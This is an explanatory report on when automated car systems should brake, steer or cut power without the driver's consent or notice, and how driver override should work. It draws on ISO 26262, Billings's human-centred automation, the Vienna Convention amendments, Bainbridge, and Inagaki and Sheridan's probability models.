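# When a Car Should Act on a Fault Without Alerting the Driver, and How Driver Override Should Work

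## What counts as a fault, and what a car can do about it

Most new cars can brake, steer or cut engine power without a command from the driver when sensors or software detect a failed part, an imminent collision, or a driver who no longer seems fit to drive. Engineers and safety researchers call this an intervention. They disagree about whether the car must warn the driver first, whether it may ever leave the driver uninformed, and how easily the driver should be able to overrule it.

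Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while the driver reads a message on a phone, and the camera that finds the lane markings stops working. The car could switch to a second camera and carry on as before. It could carry on more slowly with its remaining sensors. It could sound an alert and keep steering for ten seconds while the driver looks up, or sound the alert and stop steering at once. Or it could, without the driver's help, pull over to the hard shoulder or, failing that, brake to a stop in its own lane with the hazard lights on.

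In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road safety regulator, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) discuss nearly all of these options for a system that steers continuously to keep the car in its lane. They allow the system to let go immediately only where the driver is already engaged in driving, which rules that option out here. They acknowledge that stopping in the lane might otherwise count as unsafe, but include it because it may be better than letting a malfunctioning system continue at full speed.

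The choice is hard because the car can travel a long way while it waits for the driver. In ten seconds, it covers 333 metres at a steady 120 km/h, or 167 metres at 60 km/h. If it starts at 120 km/h and slows gently, by 2 metres per second every second, it still covers about 233 metres in that time and ends at 48 km/h. A car could plausibly be driving itself at 120 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), a register of the UN regulation on automated lane keeping and its later amendments, shows the permitted maximum rising to 130 km/h in January 2023.

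To handle a lost sensor, BMW combined several of the options in a highly automated car that it was already testing on roads. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) describes two channels of sensors and computers, each able to drive the car, with duplicate brakes and steering. The engine has no duplicate, because a car that loses only engine power is safe enough. When a unit in the main channel fails or stops sending signals, the other control units must shut it out and switch to the fallback within 200 milliseconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 7 metres. The car must then slow down. It also issues a takeover request, a demand that the driver resume driving. If nobody responds within a certain time, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre such as braking.

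No driver could take part in a decision that must be made within a fifth of a second. By the time the person with the phone has registered the request, the car has already acted on the fault. This design both acts and alerts the driver, on different timescales, so asking which of the two the car should do is the wrong question for it.

### Three kinds of fault

Engineers use the word "fault" narrowly. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail, according to *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014). A dead camera clearly meets this definition. But cars also intervene in response to problems outside their parts and systems, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of problem.

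One kind of fault is a failure in the vehicle or its automation, which can happen even when nothing is broken. *Automated Driving* (Inagaki, 2017) gives the example of a lane-control system that lost track of the markings at an intersection, so the car entered the oncoming lane. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers treat unsafe behaviour without a malfunction under a separate standard, ISO 21448. The distinction hardly matters to the person in the driver's seat, since either way the automation has stopped doing what it was meant to do.

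Another is a danger on the road that the driver has missed, even though the car is working properly. For example, a lorry has stopped ahead and the car's radar has detected it, but the driver's foot is still on the accelerator.

The last kind of fault is a driver who is distracted, asleep or ill. The car has to infer this from indirect signs such as eye movements, head position or steering, and that inference is more likely to be wrong than the detection of a dead sensor.

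These faults are worth separating because an alert has a different effect in each case. An alert can prompt a driver who has missed the lorry to look up, which is enough if there is time. Many failures inside the car cannot be noticed from the driver's seat, so without an alert the driver may never learn of them. An alert cannot help a driver who has lost consciousness, however early it comes. The car in the opening example arguably has two faults at once, a failed camera and an inattentive driver, and the obvious remedy for the camera, telling the driver, depends on the driver paying attention.

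### Consent, notice and override

People talk about a car "taking control" as though that were a single decision. It bundles together three. Consent is whether the car waits for the driver's agreement before it acts. Notice is whether it tells the driver, and if so whether before, during or after the action. Override is whether the driver can cancel or outweigh the action. Ordinary systems, some of them decades old, already answer these questions in different combinations. Details vary between manufacturers, but the usual arrangement looks like this:

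| System | Does it wait for consent? | Does it tell the driver? | Can the driver overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid | No | A lamp flashes while it works | Not during the skid, though many cars have a button to switch it off beforehand |
| Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted enough | No | An alert sounds just before the brakes come on, or as they do | Usually, by pressing the accelerator hard or steering away |
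| Lane keeping | Only in a general way, where the driver switches the system on | A symbol lights up, and the driver feels the wheel move | Yes, with light force on the wheel |
| Reduced engine power after a fault ("limp mode") | No | A warning lamp comes on with the loss of power or after it | No, pressing the pedal harder does not bring the power back |

Emergency braking and limp mode both start without the driver's consent, but the driver can override only emergency braking with a pedal. Lane keeping is just as easy to override, even though the driver asked for it. The answer to one of the three questions for a given system therefore tells you little about the other two. Stability control is an odd case because it is unclear what overriding it in mid-skid would mean. It brakes one wheel at a time, which nobody can do with a single pedal, so the driver has no alternative command to give.

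Alerts to the driver are also graded. Becker and colleagues describe a common industry scheme in which an amber lamp indicates a moderate probability that the fault will lead to something unsafe, and a red lamp and a chime indicate a high one. Amber suits milder measures, such as restricting the speed or disengaging after a delay, and red suits immediate disengagement or a stop. Where a backup takes over so quickly that the car's path doesn't change, they still want the driver to be told afterwards that the car needs a repair, because it no longer has a spare. This alert isn't meant to get the driver to steer.

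"Override" is also ambiguous. People use it both for overruling a single braking action and for the bigger step of turning the whole system off. In May 2026 the UK proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction to the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists the proposal as under formal review.

### Two scales: who watches, and who gets told

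The best-known classification of automated cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. This report uses it only to establish who must watch the road. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must keep watching at both levels. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is on. A Level 3 driver may look away but must still respond to a takeover request. A Level 4 system does not rely on anyone responding, and Level 5 removes the remaining limits on where and when the system can operate.

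So the automation level determines whether a driver reading a phone counts as a fault. At Level 2 the reading is misuse and the car has two problems, while Level 3 systems are designed to allow it. The level doesn't determine whether the car waits for consent, gives notice or yields to an override.

An older scale comes closer to those questions. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which dealt with people operating underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. The scale has since spread to most fields where people supervise machines. In the later wording that Inagaki reproduces, the computer does nothing at step 1, and at steps 2 to 4 it only offers options, fewer at each step until it suggests just one. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at step 6 it does so unless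 the human vetoes it within a limited time. At step 7 it acts and then has to inform the human. At step 8 it informs the human only if asked, at step 9 only if it decides to, and at step 10 it acts and ignores the human. Inagaki, Itoh and Moray later added a step 6.5, where the computer tells the human what it is going to do and then does it without waiting for an answer.

Inagaki took up the scale again in a Japanese lecture, 稲垣 (2018), *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("Automated driving for what, and for whom?"), with a real machine for each of the middle steps:

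- **Step 4:** An airliner's collision-avoidance system advises the pilot to climb, and the pilot may disregard it.
- **Step 5:** A more advanced version flies the climb itself once the pilot presses a button to agree.
- **Step 6:** After a sudden loss of cabin pressure, an aircraft announces an emergency descent and counts down, and it descends unless the crew refuse in time.
- **Step 6.5:** A Japanese train protection system brakes a train that is approaching a stop signal too fast, and tells the driver as it does so.
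- **Step 7:** When one engine of a twin-engined aircraft fails, the aircraft moves its own rudder to stop the nose swinging round, and reports it afterwards.

Up to step 5, the machine does nothing without the operator's consent. At step 6 the operator has only a limited time to refuse, and from step 6.5 onwards they can't refuse at all. The steps after that differ only in what notice the operator gets. The rudder could move by the same amount at step 7 and at step 10; the difference is whether the pilots find out. The top four steps therefore don't rank machines by capability, although people sometimes read the whole scale that way.

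The scale has no place for override, though, apart from the veto at step 6, which comes before the action. Emergency braking with an alert sits at about 6.5 and limp mode at about 7, yet a driver can stop the braking but not limp mode. The scale can't show this difference because it puts three separate choices on a single line.

### How long a fault may last, and whether a driver could cope

Neither scale gives any help with *when* a car has to act without waiting. For that, engineers use two ideas from ISO 26262.

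The fault-tolerant time interval is the time from the occurrence of a fault to the violation of a safety goal, in the definition that *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) uses. A safety goal is a top-level requirement such as not leaving the lane. The clock starts when the fault occurs, which may be some while before anything detects it. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which borrows the scheme for networked devices, divides what has to happen into a detection time, from the fault to its discovery, and a reaction time, from the discovery to a controlled state. For a car to be safe the two must fit inside the interval:

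detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

If the plan relies on the driver, the reaction time includes the driver's response. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which inattentive drivers began to steer about 700 milliseconds after a sound or vibration, and others in which drivers took about ten seconds to return their attention to the road. At 120 km/h, a car travels 23 metres in the first case and 333 in the second. The shorter time covers only a reflexive movement of the wheel, not an understanding of the traffic, but even that is longer than the 200 milliseconds that BMW's engineers had for switching channels. A slow puncture may leave minutes, in which case a dashboard lamp could well be enough. ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify this interval and divide it up but, according to the 2019 paper, gives very little guidance on how.

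The other idea is controllability, the ability of the people involved, usually the driver, to avoid harm by reacting in time. It runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable. Engineers combine it with the severity of the possible injuries and how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter to assign a safety integrity level from A to D, where D imposes the strictest requirements on the design. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. Level D applies only when the harm is life-threatening, the situation is an everyday one and controllability is C3. For the same harm and situation, C2 gives level C and C1 gives level B.

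Becker and colleagues applied this to a car that suddenly loses its lane centring. They rated the loss B for a Level 1 system, or a Level 2 system whose driver is engaged, and D for a Level 2 system whose driver is not engaged and for Level 3 and above. They rated the inattentive Level 2 driver separately because reports of misuse had convinced them that owners do not always watch the road as the manual tells them to. The rating rises from B to D when nobody is paying attention, even though the fault and the road are the same. A car can also lower the rating by slowing down. Schmid and colleagues hold BMW's main channel to D in normal driving but its fallback channel only to B, reasoning that the car decelerates once the fallback takes over.

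All this works less well as the driver does less. Shinde and colleagues point out that the controllability classes assume an attentive driver, and propose rating the car's own fallback instead for Levels 4 and 5. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard for such cars, so they assumed the worst case and used C3.

One of their ratings did not depend on the driver. They gave a D at every level, including Level 1, to faults where the lane-centring system steers too much rather than dropping out. Since only C3 can produce a D, they must have judged that in at least one ordinary driving situation even a driver who is watching the road could not be counted on to correct such a fault. An attentive driver can compensate far more easily when the system stops steering than when it steers the wrong way.

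## The view that the driver must keep the last word

Ratings like those of Becker and colleagues treat the driver as one more part of the system, reliable when watching the road and unreliable otherwise. An older view starts from who is held responsible for a crash. Its supporters argue that if the driver is responsible, the car should report the fault and let the driver decide what to do.

The most developed version of this view comes from aviation. In a NASA report, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) called it human-centred automation, meaning automation that works cooperatively with its human operators towards stated objectives. He was worried by a series of accidents in which the automation had worked as designed but in a mode unsafe in the circumstances, or had reached its limits without the crew noticing. He followed the report with a book, usually dated 1997.

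### The argument from responsibility

Billings laid out his principles as a chain, starting from responsibility. With "driver" in place of "pilot", it runs roughly like this:

1. The driver bears the ultimate responsibility for safety.
2. The driver must therefore be in command.
3. To command effectively, the driver must be involved.
4. To be involved, the driver must be informed.
5. The driver must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail.
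6. The automation must therefore be predictable, or the driver could not recognise a failure.
7. The automation must also monitor the driver, because people fail too.
8. Driver and automation must each know what the other is trying to do.

This view assumes that the driver is responsible. Billings assumed the same of pilots in command, to whom US regulations give almost unlimited authority. But responsibility is set by law and custom, and lawmakers can shift it. The assumption fits a driver using an assistance system, who must watch the road throughout, much better than one using an automated driving system, who may look away while it is on.

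The argument that drivers must have command because they are responsible rests on fairness. Dekker, who helped with the book as a research assistant, recalls in *Human-centred automation for ATM* (2014) that Billings insisted nobody can hold air traffic controllers responsible for something over which they lack full authority. That seems right, but the unfairness could be removed by either giving the person authority or taking away the responsibility, and the argument doesn't favour either. Requiring "full" authority also seems too strong. Drivers have no say over stability control in mid-skid, and hardly anyone thinks this makes it unfair to hold them responsible for their driving. A talk on the same principles, reposted online as *issues concerning human centered* (2017), more modestly takes full authority to mean having the means to intervene constructively. This is easier to accept, but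 designers must do more to provide it, since a pedal doesn't give drivers the means to intervene if they have no time to press it.

The premises about involvement and information matter most for alerts. A driver who doesn't know about a fault can't decide anything about it. According to the talk, alarms alone are not enough, because operators also need to know that the machine is still working properly. A car might display the lane markings its camera can see, as well as turn on a light when the camera loses them. But Billings thought that too much information could cut pilots off from their aircraft, just as too little could. So these premises support telling drivers about any fault that changes what they may have to do, but they give less support to interrupting drivers every time one computer takes over from another.

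Predictability is harder to achieve in a car than in a cockpit. Billings cited a finding that pilots of highly automated aircraft often ask "What's it doing now?", and thought they shouldn't need to. For emergency manoeuvres that leave no time for an explanation, he suggested either giving pilots information in advance, as collision-avoidance systems do when they point out nearby traffic before calling for a manoeuvre, or making sure pilots know the rules so well that they have already accepted the action. Such advance consent suits airline pilots, who train on each type of aircraft, but many drivers presumably learn what their emergency braking does only when it first activates.

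The premise that the machine should monitor the human fits awkwardly with the rest. If a car detects a driver's mistake and the driver ignores the warning, the car must either act or let the mistake continue. The ground-proximity devices of 1991 only warned pilots, but Billings expected designers to make them able to act independently, and asked whether this should be allowed. He held that automation should take command only in situations defined in advance, and that even then the pilot must be able to countermand it easily. The MD-11 airliner already reconfigured some of its own systems after certain failures without the pilots' consent. Pilots could look up what it had done and reverse it, though nobody encouraged them to. So even Billings did not insist that the machine always wait for consent, though he was much firmer that pilots should be notified and able to override it.

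### The same view in treaty law

Road law contained a version of this view before Billings wrote his. Article 8 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), agreed in Vienna, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control his vehicle". Article 13 requires drivers to keep the vehicle under control "in all circumstances", so that they can perform any manoeuvre required of them. The drafters were almost certainly not thinking of software, since the same sentence of Article 8 also covers people guiding animals.

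Read literally, these articles might forbid a car to brake or steer against the driver's wishes. OICA, the international carmakers' association, noted in *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) that the wording had led to discussion of whether modern assistance systems were compatible with the convention. Governments were already arguing about remedies, including a proposal to treat any vehicle approved under the UN's technical regulations as automatically in line with the convention. According to UNECE (2010), the UN commission whose working parties deal with these rules, Germany and France objected that such a general rule would contravene the principles of Article 8.

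Both countries later joined Belgium, Italy and Austria in proposing a compromise, which came into force on 23 March 2016, according to the treaty database entry *Amendments to Articles 8 and 39 of the Convention on Road Traffic* (Kingdom of the Netherlands, 2014). Under the new wording, printed in the Dutch treaty series as *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer*, a system that influences how a vehicle is driven conforms to Articles 8 and 13 if it meets the international technical rules for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

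Under the amendment, a system that meets the technical rules needs no override, although those rules may themselves require one. Other systems need either an override or an off switch, so a button that disables the system before the journey would be enough, even if the driver could not stop an action already under way. An earlier draft, in UNECE's *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic, 1968* (2010), was stricter because it called for systems that drivers could both override at any time and switch off.

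Article 34bis moves further from the original idea. Eight governments, including France's, proposed it to provide legal certainty (UNECE, 2020). Under the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), the requirement to have a driver counts as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and with domestic law on its operation. The system must do all the real-time work of driving on a sustained basis, including monitoring the road and responding to events. The article applies only within the territory of the state whose rules the system meets. The UK had not accepted it by October 2021. It took effect on 14 July 2022, according to the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* (2021).

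Billings's point about fairness could still hold after this change. Article 34bis drops the requirement that somebody be driving, but it gives the person in the driver's seat no new authority over the machine. It also leaves open who is responsible for a crash.

### Reasons that only the driver has

Another argument, a practical one, for letting people overrule machines is that people sometimes have information the machine lacks. Billings held that humans can pick out signals from noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer had imagined. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, concluded that operators' experience and judgement are necessary because no designer can foresee every possibility in a complex environment.

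A driver may have a reason to keep going that the car cannot detect, even if every working sensor is accurate. The car might lose a sensor and start to pull over while the driver is rushing a passenger with a suspected heart attack to hospital. Or somebody might try to force the door at a red light, and the car will not move off because another person is standing in front of the bumper.

Such cases are probably rare, and they may be hard to recognise because a driver with an excellent reason may press the accelerator in exactly the same way as one who has panicked. They also support letting the driver override the car much more than they support making the car wait for consent. The driver on the way to hospital loses little if the car begins to slow down and then accepts an override, but could lose a great deal if the car doesn't allow one.

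Keeping the last word appeals to people partly for reasons other than safety. Dekker reports that Billings had found systems that limited controllers' authority without making this obvious to them. Billings considered this unethical as well as unsafe, and thought it showed a lack of trust between developers and users. Operators seem to feel something similar. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) mentions an automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there. On this view, a competent adult loses something when a machine takes over, even if the machine is right. The claim is weaker for driving than for a decision about one's own medical treatment, because the other people on the road have not agreed to share the risk.

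### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper is better known for describing a problem that arises when operators keep the authority to step in but seldom use it. It draws mostly on industrial control rooms, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to handle whatever they could not automate, including emergencies.

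By then the operator may be badly placed to help, even though an emergency calls for more skill than usual. Manual skills fade without use, especially the sense of when and how hard to correct, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and set the process swinging. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

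Someone who wants drivers to keep the last word can use all this to argue for keeping them involved. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because good automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it until it is too late. A lane-keeping system might do this by steadily correcting for a tyre that is losing pressure. The driver would feel nothing unusual until the system reached its limit, and would then have to deal with the whole problem at once.

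But the paper supports the opposing view at least as strongly. Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes decisions because it makes them faster and better, a human who has to check them in real time has "an impossible task". For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever it cost. She thought a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. With somewhat slower failures, operators might gain time through thoroughly practised reactions, but only if they trained frequently on a realistic simulator. Private drivers get no such training. A car is easier to stop than an aircraft, but stopping in a motorway lane hardly meets her condition for automatic shutdown.

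Drivers' skills may fade more slowly than a plant operator's, because most people with assistance systems still do some driving by hand. The loss of awareness seems more likely to apply to drivers too, since a driver can lose track of the traffic after a short time looking at a phone. This supports early alerts and regular practice, but not relying on an inattentive driver in the last two seconds.

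### Authority without time

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that the human must have final authority in some contexts but not in others. A driver can fail to notice a danger or can misjudge it, and even a driver who understands the situation perfectly may have no time left to act. They write that it may then be unwise to blame the driver just because the driver had full authority. They accept that a machine that takes over on its own judgement departs from Billings's principles, but they argue from a probability model that safety may require it.

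The time drivers need to take over makes the objection hard to dismiss. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite research in which drivers took two to 26 seconds to take over from automation, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 67 to 867 metres. They call the resulting responsibility nominal, meaning that the law and the manufacturer assign it to a driver who may not reasonably be able to exercise it. Pilots have had a similar problem. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, considers the great failure of cockpit automation to be that pilots who handed over control still felt responsible and were confident they could get it back on demand.

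This objection defeats any version of the view on which the car must always wait for the driver. It is weaker against what Billings proposed. If being in command requires the means to intervene constructively, a driver with half a second left is not in command, so Billings's principles also count against making the car wait for that driver. The objection also doesn't show that the car should resist a driver who has time to act and wants it to do something else.

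### Control without hands on the wheel

A more recent idea, meaningful human control, is also concerned with responsibility but doesn't require anyone to be operating the machine. It came out of the debate about autonomous weapons in 2015. Calvert and colleagues apply it to cars, using two conditions that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018.

The tracking condition is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons, which can be as general as not wanting to injure anyone or as specific as wanting a comfortable ride. The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and that they may be held morally responsible for what it does. That person could be the driver, a designer or somebody in a control centre.

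A car that brakes for a child meets the tracking condition even if the driver's foot is on the accelerator, because the driver doesn't want to hit a child. But if the car stops at the roadside against the driver's wishes with a heart attack patient on board, it responds to a general reason for caution and not to the more urgent reason to keep going. The condition does not settle which reason should take priority when they conflict, so a designer who accepts it still has to decide when the driver's reason counts for more. An override is one way for the driver to signal that it does.

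Tracing has more to do with what people know about the car. A driver who has never heard of a system cannot be the person who understands it, and the pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were in that position. A manufacturer could still satisfy the tracing condition with an intervention that the driver cannot override, if its engineers understood the system's limits and accepted responsibility for what it did. It could not satisfy the condition just by stating in the handbook that the driver is always responsible.

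## The view that the car may take control when the driver is too late

On this view, the driver should control the car nearly all the time, but the car may take over a single action for a few seconds when waiting for the driver would probably mean a crash. Billings thought that the user almost always knows more about the state of the world than the machine does. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, replies that this depends on the user. Drivers lack a pilot's training, and their abilities change with age and even from hour to hour.

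Drivers make mistakes, but the car might not do any better. Inagaki and Sheridan think that if the computer always chose the right action, it would be almost obvious that it may act, because drivers sometimes ignore warnings and always need time to interpret them. They therefore modeled a computer that can be wrong about the traffic, the driver, or both.

### Two ways for a driver to go wrong

In any situation, an action by the driver may be necessary, merely allowable, or wrong, and the computer either detects the driver doing it or doesn't. The driver needs help in two of the six combinations. In the braking case (α in the paper), the car ahead slows sharply and the computer detects no braking from a distracted driver. In the lane-change case (β), the computer detects the driver starting to move into the next lane, where a faster car is coming up from behind.

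The car can support the driver by warning or by action. It can warn the driver to brake or to stop steering, and leave the response to them, or it can apply the brakes or resist the steering itself.

### The braking case

The computer first classifies the traffic as safe or unsafe. If it classifies the traffic as unsafe, and only then, it checks whether the driver is braking. It helps the driver if it determines that they are not braking.

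U means that the traffic is unsafe, S that it is safe, A that the driver is acting, and NA that the driver is not. A symbol in quotation marks stands for the computer's classification, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classifies the traffic as unsafe when it is.

Suppose that the danger is real and the driver is not braking. To issue a correct warning, the computer must get both checks right. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors in the two checks are statistically independent, meaning that a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other neither more nor less likely, so the probabilities multiply. The driver then still has to respond:

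P(warning prevents the crash) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver acts | warning)

Automatic braking needs the same two verdicts and nothing from the driver:

P(action prevents the crash) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Action prevents at least as many of these crashes as warning does, because a warning also depends on the driver responding in time. If the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 98% of failures to brake, and 60% of drivers respond to a warning in time, then warning prevents 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.6, or 56%, of the crashes, and action prevents 0.95 × 0.98, or 93%. Better sensors would not close the gap, because even with perfect ones warning would prevent only 60%.

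The computer can also help when it shouldn't. If the driver is already braking and the computer misses this, it gives unnecessary support with probability P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A). Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare, since a car can easily tell whether somebody is pressing its brake pedal. If the road is safe and the computer thinks otherwise, it gives a false warning or brakes for nothing:

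P(false support) = P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

This probability is the same for warning and for action, because the same verdict triggers either. But a false warning annoys the driver and erodes trust in the system, while false braking may get the car hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this but don't weigh it against the crashes avoided. Their formulas show that action prevents more of the crashes it is aimed at than a warning does, but not that it is safer overall.

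### How likely the danger must be

A simple calculation can fill the gap. It is an illustration with invented numbers and is not part of Inagaki and Sheridan's paper. Suppose the computer has concluded that the traffic is unsafe and that the driver is not braking. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss from a crash, B the loss from braking unnecessarily, W the loss from a false warning, and r the probability that a warned driver acts in time. Assume that automatic braking always prevents the crash.

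If the car only warns, its expected cost is p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)W, where the first term comes from real dangers to which the driver fails to respond and the second from false warnings. If it brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p)B. Braking is the cheaper choice when

p / (1 − p) > (B − W) / ((1 − r)L)

If a crash counts as 100 units, false braking as 5 and a false warning as 1, and r stays at 0.6, the right-hand side is 4/40. The car should then brake once the danger is more than about 9% likely. If the driver would respond to 95% of warnings, the threshold rises to 44%.

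The car could also do nothing, with an expected loss of pL. A warning is better than doing nothing when p / (1 − p) is greater than W / (rL), which here means the danger is more than about 1.6% likely. So with these numbers the car should do nothing below 1.6%, warn between 1.6% and 9%, and brake above 9%.

The band in which a warning alone is best narrows as the driver becomes less likely to respond. It disappears when r, the chance that a warning will work, falls to W/B, the harm of a false warning divided by the harm of a false intervention (here 20%). This gives "too late" a fairly definite meaning: the driver is too late when r is below W/B. Even then, the car can sound an alert as it brakes.

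Real emergencies are rare, so even a threshold of 9% can be hard to reach. Suppose the computer makes ten million checks on drivers who are not braking, and the traffic is unsafe in 1,000 of them. If it recognises 95% of the dangers and mistakes safe traffic for unsafe one time in a thousand, it will report 950 real dangers and about 10,000 false ones. That makes p 8.7%, so the car should only warn. If the computer made a tenth as many false reports, p would be 49% and the car should brake. Only data from real traffic can show which rate of false reports is closer to the truth.

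Inagaki and Sheridan mention that a simple way to reduce false verdicts is to wait as long as possible and collect more information. But a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Under the cost rule, waiting raises p and lowers r, and both changes favour braking over warning. This fits the layered design in Inagaki's 2008 paper, where the car helps the driver perceive the situation, then warns, and acts only if the problem persists or little time remains.

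However, the computer shouldn't treat an unanswered warning by itself as further evidence of danger, because a driver who can see that the road is clear won't brake either.

### The lane-change case

Here the computer works in the opposite order, first inferring whether the driver is about to change lanes and, if so, checking whether the next lane is free. It has to infer this before the car has moved much. One method that Inagaki describes counts how often the driver has looked at the side mirror in the last ten seconds. Drivers look in mirrors for other reasons too, so the computer is more likely to be wrong about an intended lane change than about a foot on the brake.

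If the computer decides to act, it has two ways of doing so. Under hard protection, the car disregards the driver's steering for a while and the driver cannot override it. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer than usual, but the driver can still turn it by using more force. For a driver who really is steering into danger, the formulas are:

P(hard protection prevents the crash) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

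P(soft protection prevents the crash) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up | soft protection)

P(warning prevents the crash) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up | warning)

Hard protection ranks highest because its success doesn't depend on the driver. The formulas don't rank the other two, because their order depends on whether more drivers heed a stiff wheel than a sound, which is a question for experiments.

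When the lane is free, a warning, soft protection and hard protection all interfere wrongly with the same probability, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). The driver can ignore a wrong warning and override soft protection, but hard protection blocks a safe lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that engineers can make such errors very rare. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and no single threshold suits everyone, because drivers differ on how large a gap is large enough.

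A more serious problem is that the model includes only one danger at a time. In one of the Japanese lectures, 稲垣 asks what would happen if a tanker full of petrol braked suddenly ahead, too close for the driver to stop. The driver swerves towards the next lane without time to check for cars behind. Under hard protection, the wheel is locked, or the car continues straight on however far the driver turns it. The astonished driver turns harder and may still hit the tanker. Under the formula, hard protection has prevented a crash because it kept the car out of the path of the one behind. Soft protection would have let the driver choose the lesser risk. In a later simulator study, *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, Alzamili (2020) found that this kind of rear-end crash was more common with steering that drivers could not override.

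稲垣 prefers soft protection for lane changes because the computer can't determine what the driver is thinking. The driver may have missed the approaching car, may have seen it and judged it far enough away, or may be swerving on purpose. But a mistaken driver can override the protection and crash.

Hard protection is easier to justify when the driver's action doesn't match the driver's intention. Psychologists call this a slip, as opposed to a mistake, where the intention is wrong. 稲垣's example is a driver in a car park who means to brake but stamps on the accelerator. A device that recognises the car park from camera images and detects the hard press on the pedal can hold the car back and apply the brakes. Overriding the pedal to do what the driver intended seems right, as long as the computer's guess about the intention is nearly certain to be correct.

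### Errors that go together, and drivers who adapt

Whether the computer's errors are independent matters less for preventing crashes than one might expect. If the computer gets one check right 95% of the time and the other 98%, it gets both right between 93% and 95% of the time, however the errors are related.

Whether errors are independent matters much more for false interventions that require two errors at once. Suppose the computer wrongly infers a lane change 5% of the time and wrongly reports a car in the next lane 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, they coincide 0.1% of the time, but if they tend to occur together, the figure could be as high as 2%, or twenty times as high. Inagaki and Sheridan call this combination negligible, on the stated assumption that the errors are independent. Heavy rain could make both errors more likely, since a nervous driver may check the mirrors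 more often while the rear camera's view is poorer.

The driver's response to a warning also varies. In *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support*, Itoh reports an experiment in which distracted drivers followed a car that braked at various rates. At the hardest braking, 0.65 g, drivers without an alarm had 10 collisions in 200 trials. With an alarm timed to each driver's usual moment of braking, they had 3, and with an earlier alarm calculated from stopping distances, they had none.

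The early alarm looks best on these figures, but it seems to have changed how drivers decided when to brake. Itoh suggests that they began braking in response to the alarm rather than to signs of danger. In an earlier experiment that Itoh cites, some drivers made this change after experiencing early alarms, and braking came significantly later when the system failed to give one. The alarm timed to the driver's own habits did not appear to have this effect. So a car that only warns can also make its driver dependent, and the 60% in the worked example could rise while the driver's unaided performance got worse.

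Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas assume the driver is already late and do not account for how often that happens. If drivers pay less attention because they expect the car to brake for them, more of them will be late. In the worked example, 44% of late drivers crash despite a warning and 7% despite automatic braking. Automatic braking would therefore lose its advantage only if drivers were late more than six times as often with it. If drivers responded to 90% of warnings, being late a little over twice as often would erase the advantage.

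Inagaki (2011) explains in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* that Japanese regulators limited emergency braking to reducing the damage from a collision because they feared that drivers would stop watching the traffic if it prevented collisions altogether. Inagaki thinks this fear is misplaced for a system that works only in emergencies. Drivers rarely see it operate, so they have little experience on which to base trust. It acts for only a few seconds, so they can't do anything useful with the attention they save, and they have no time to correct it if it fails. Inagaki doubts that anyone would risk their life by relying on such a system.

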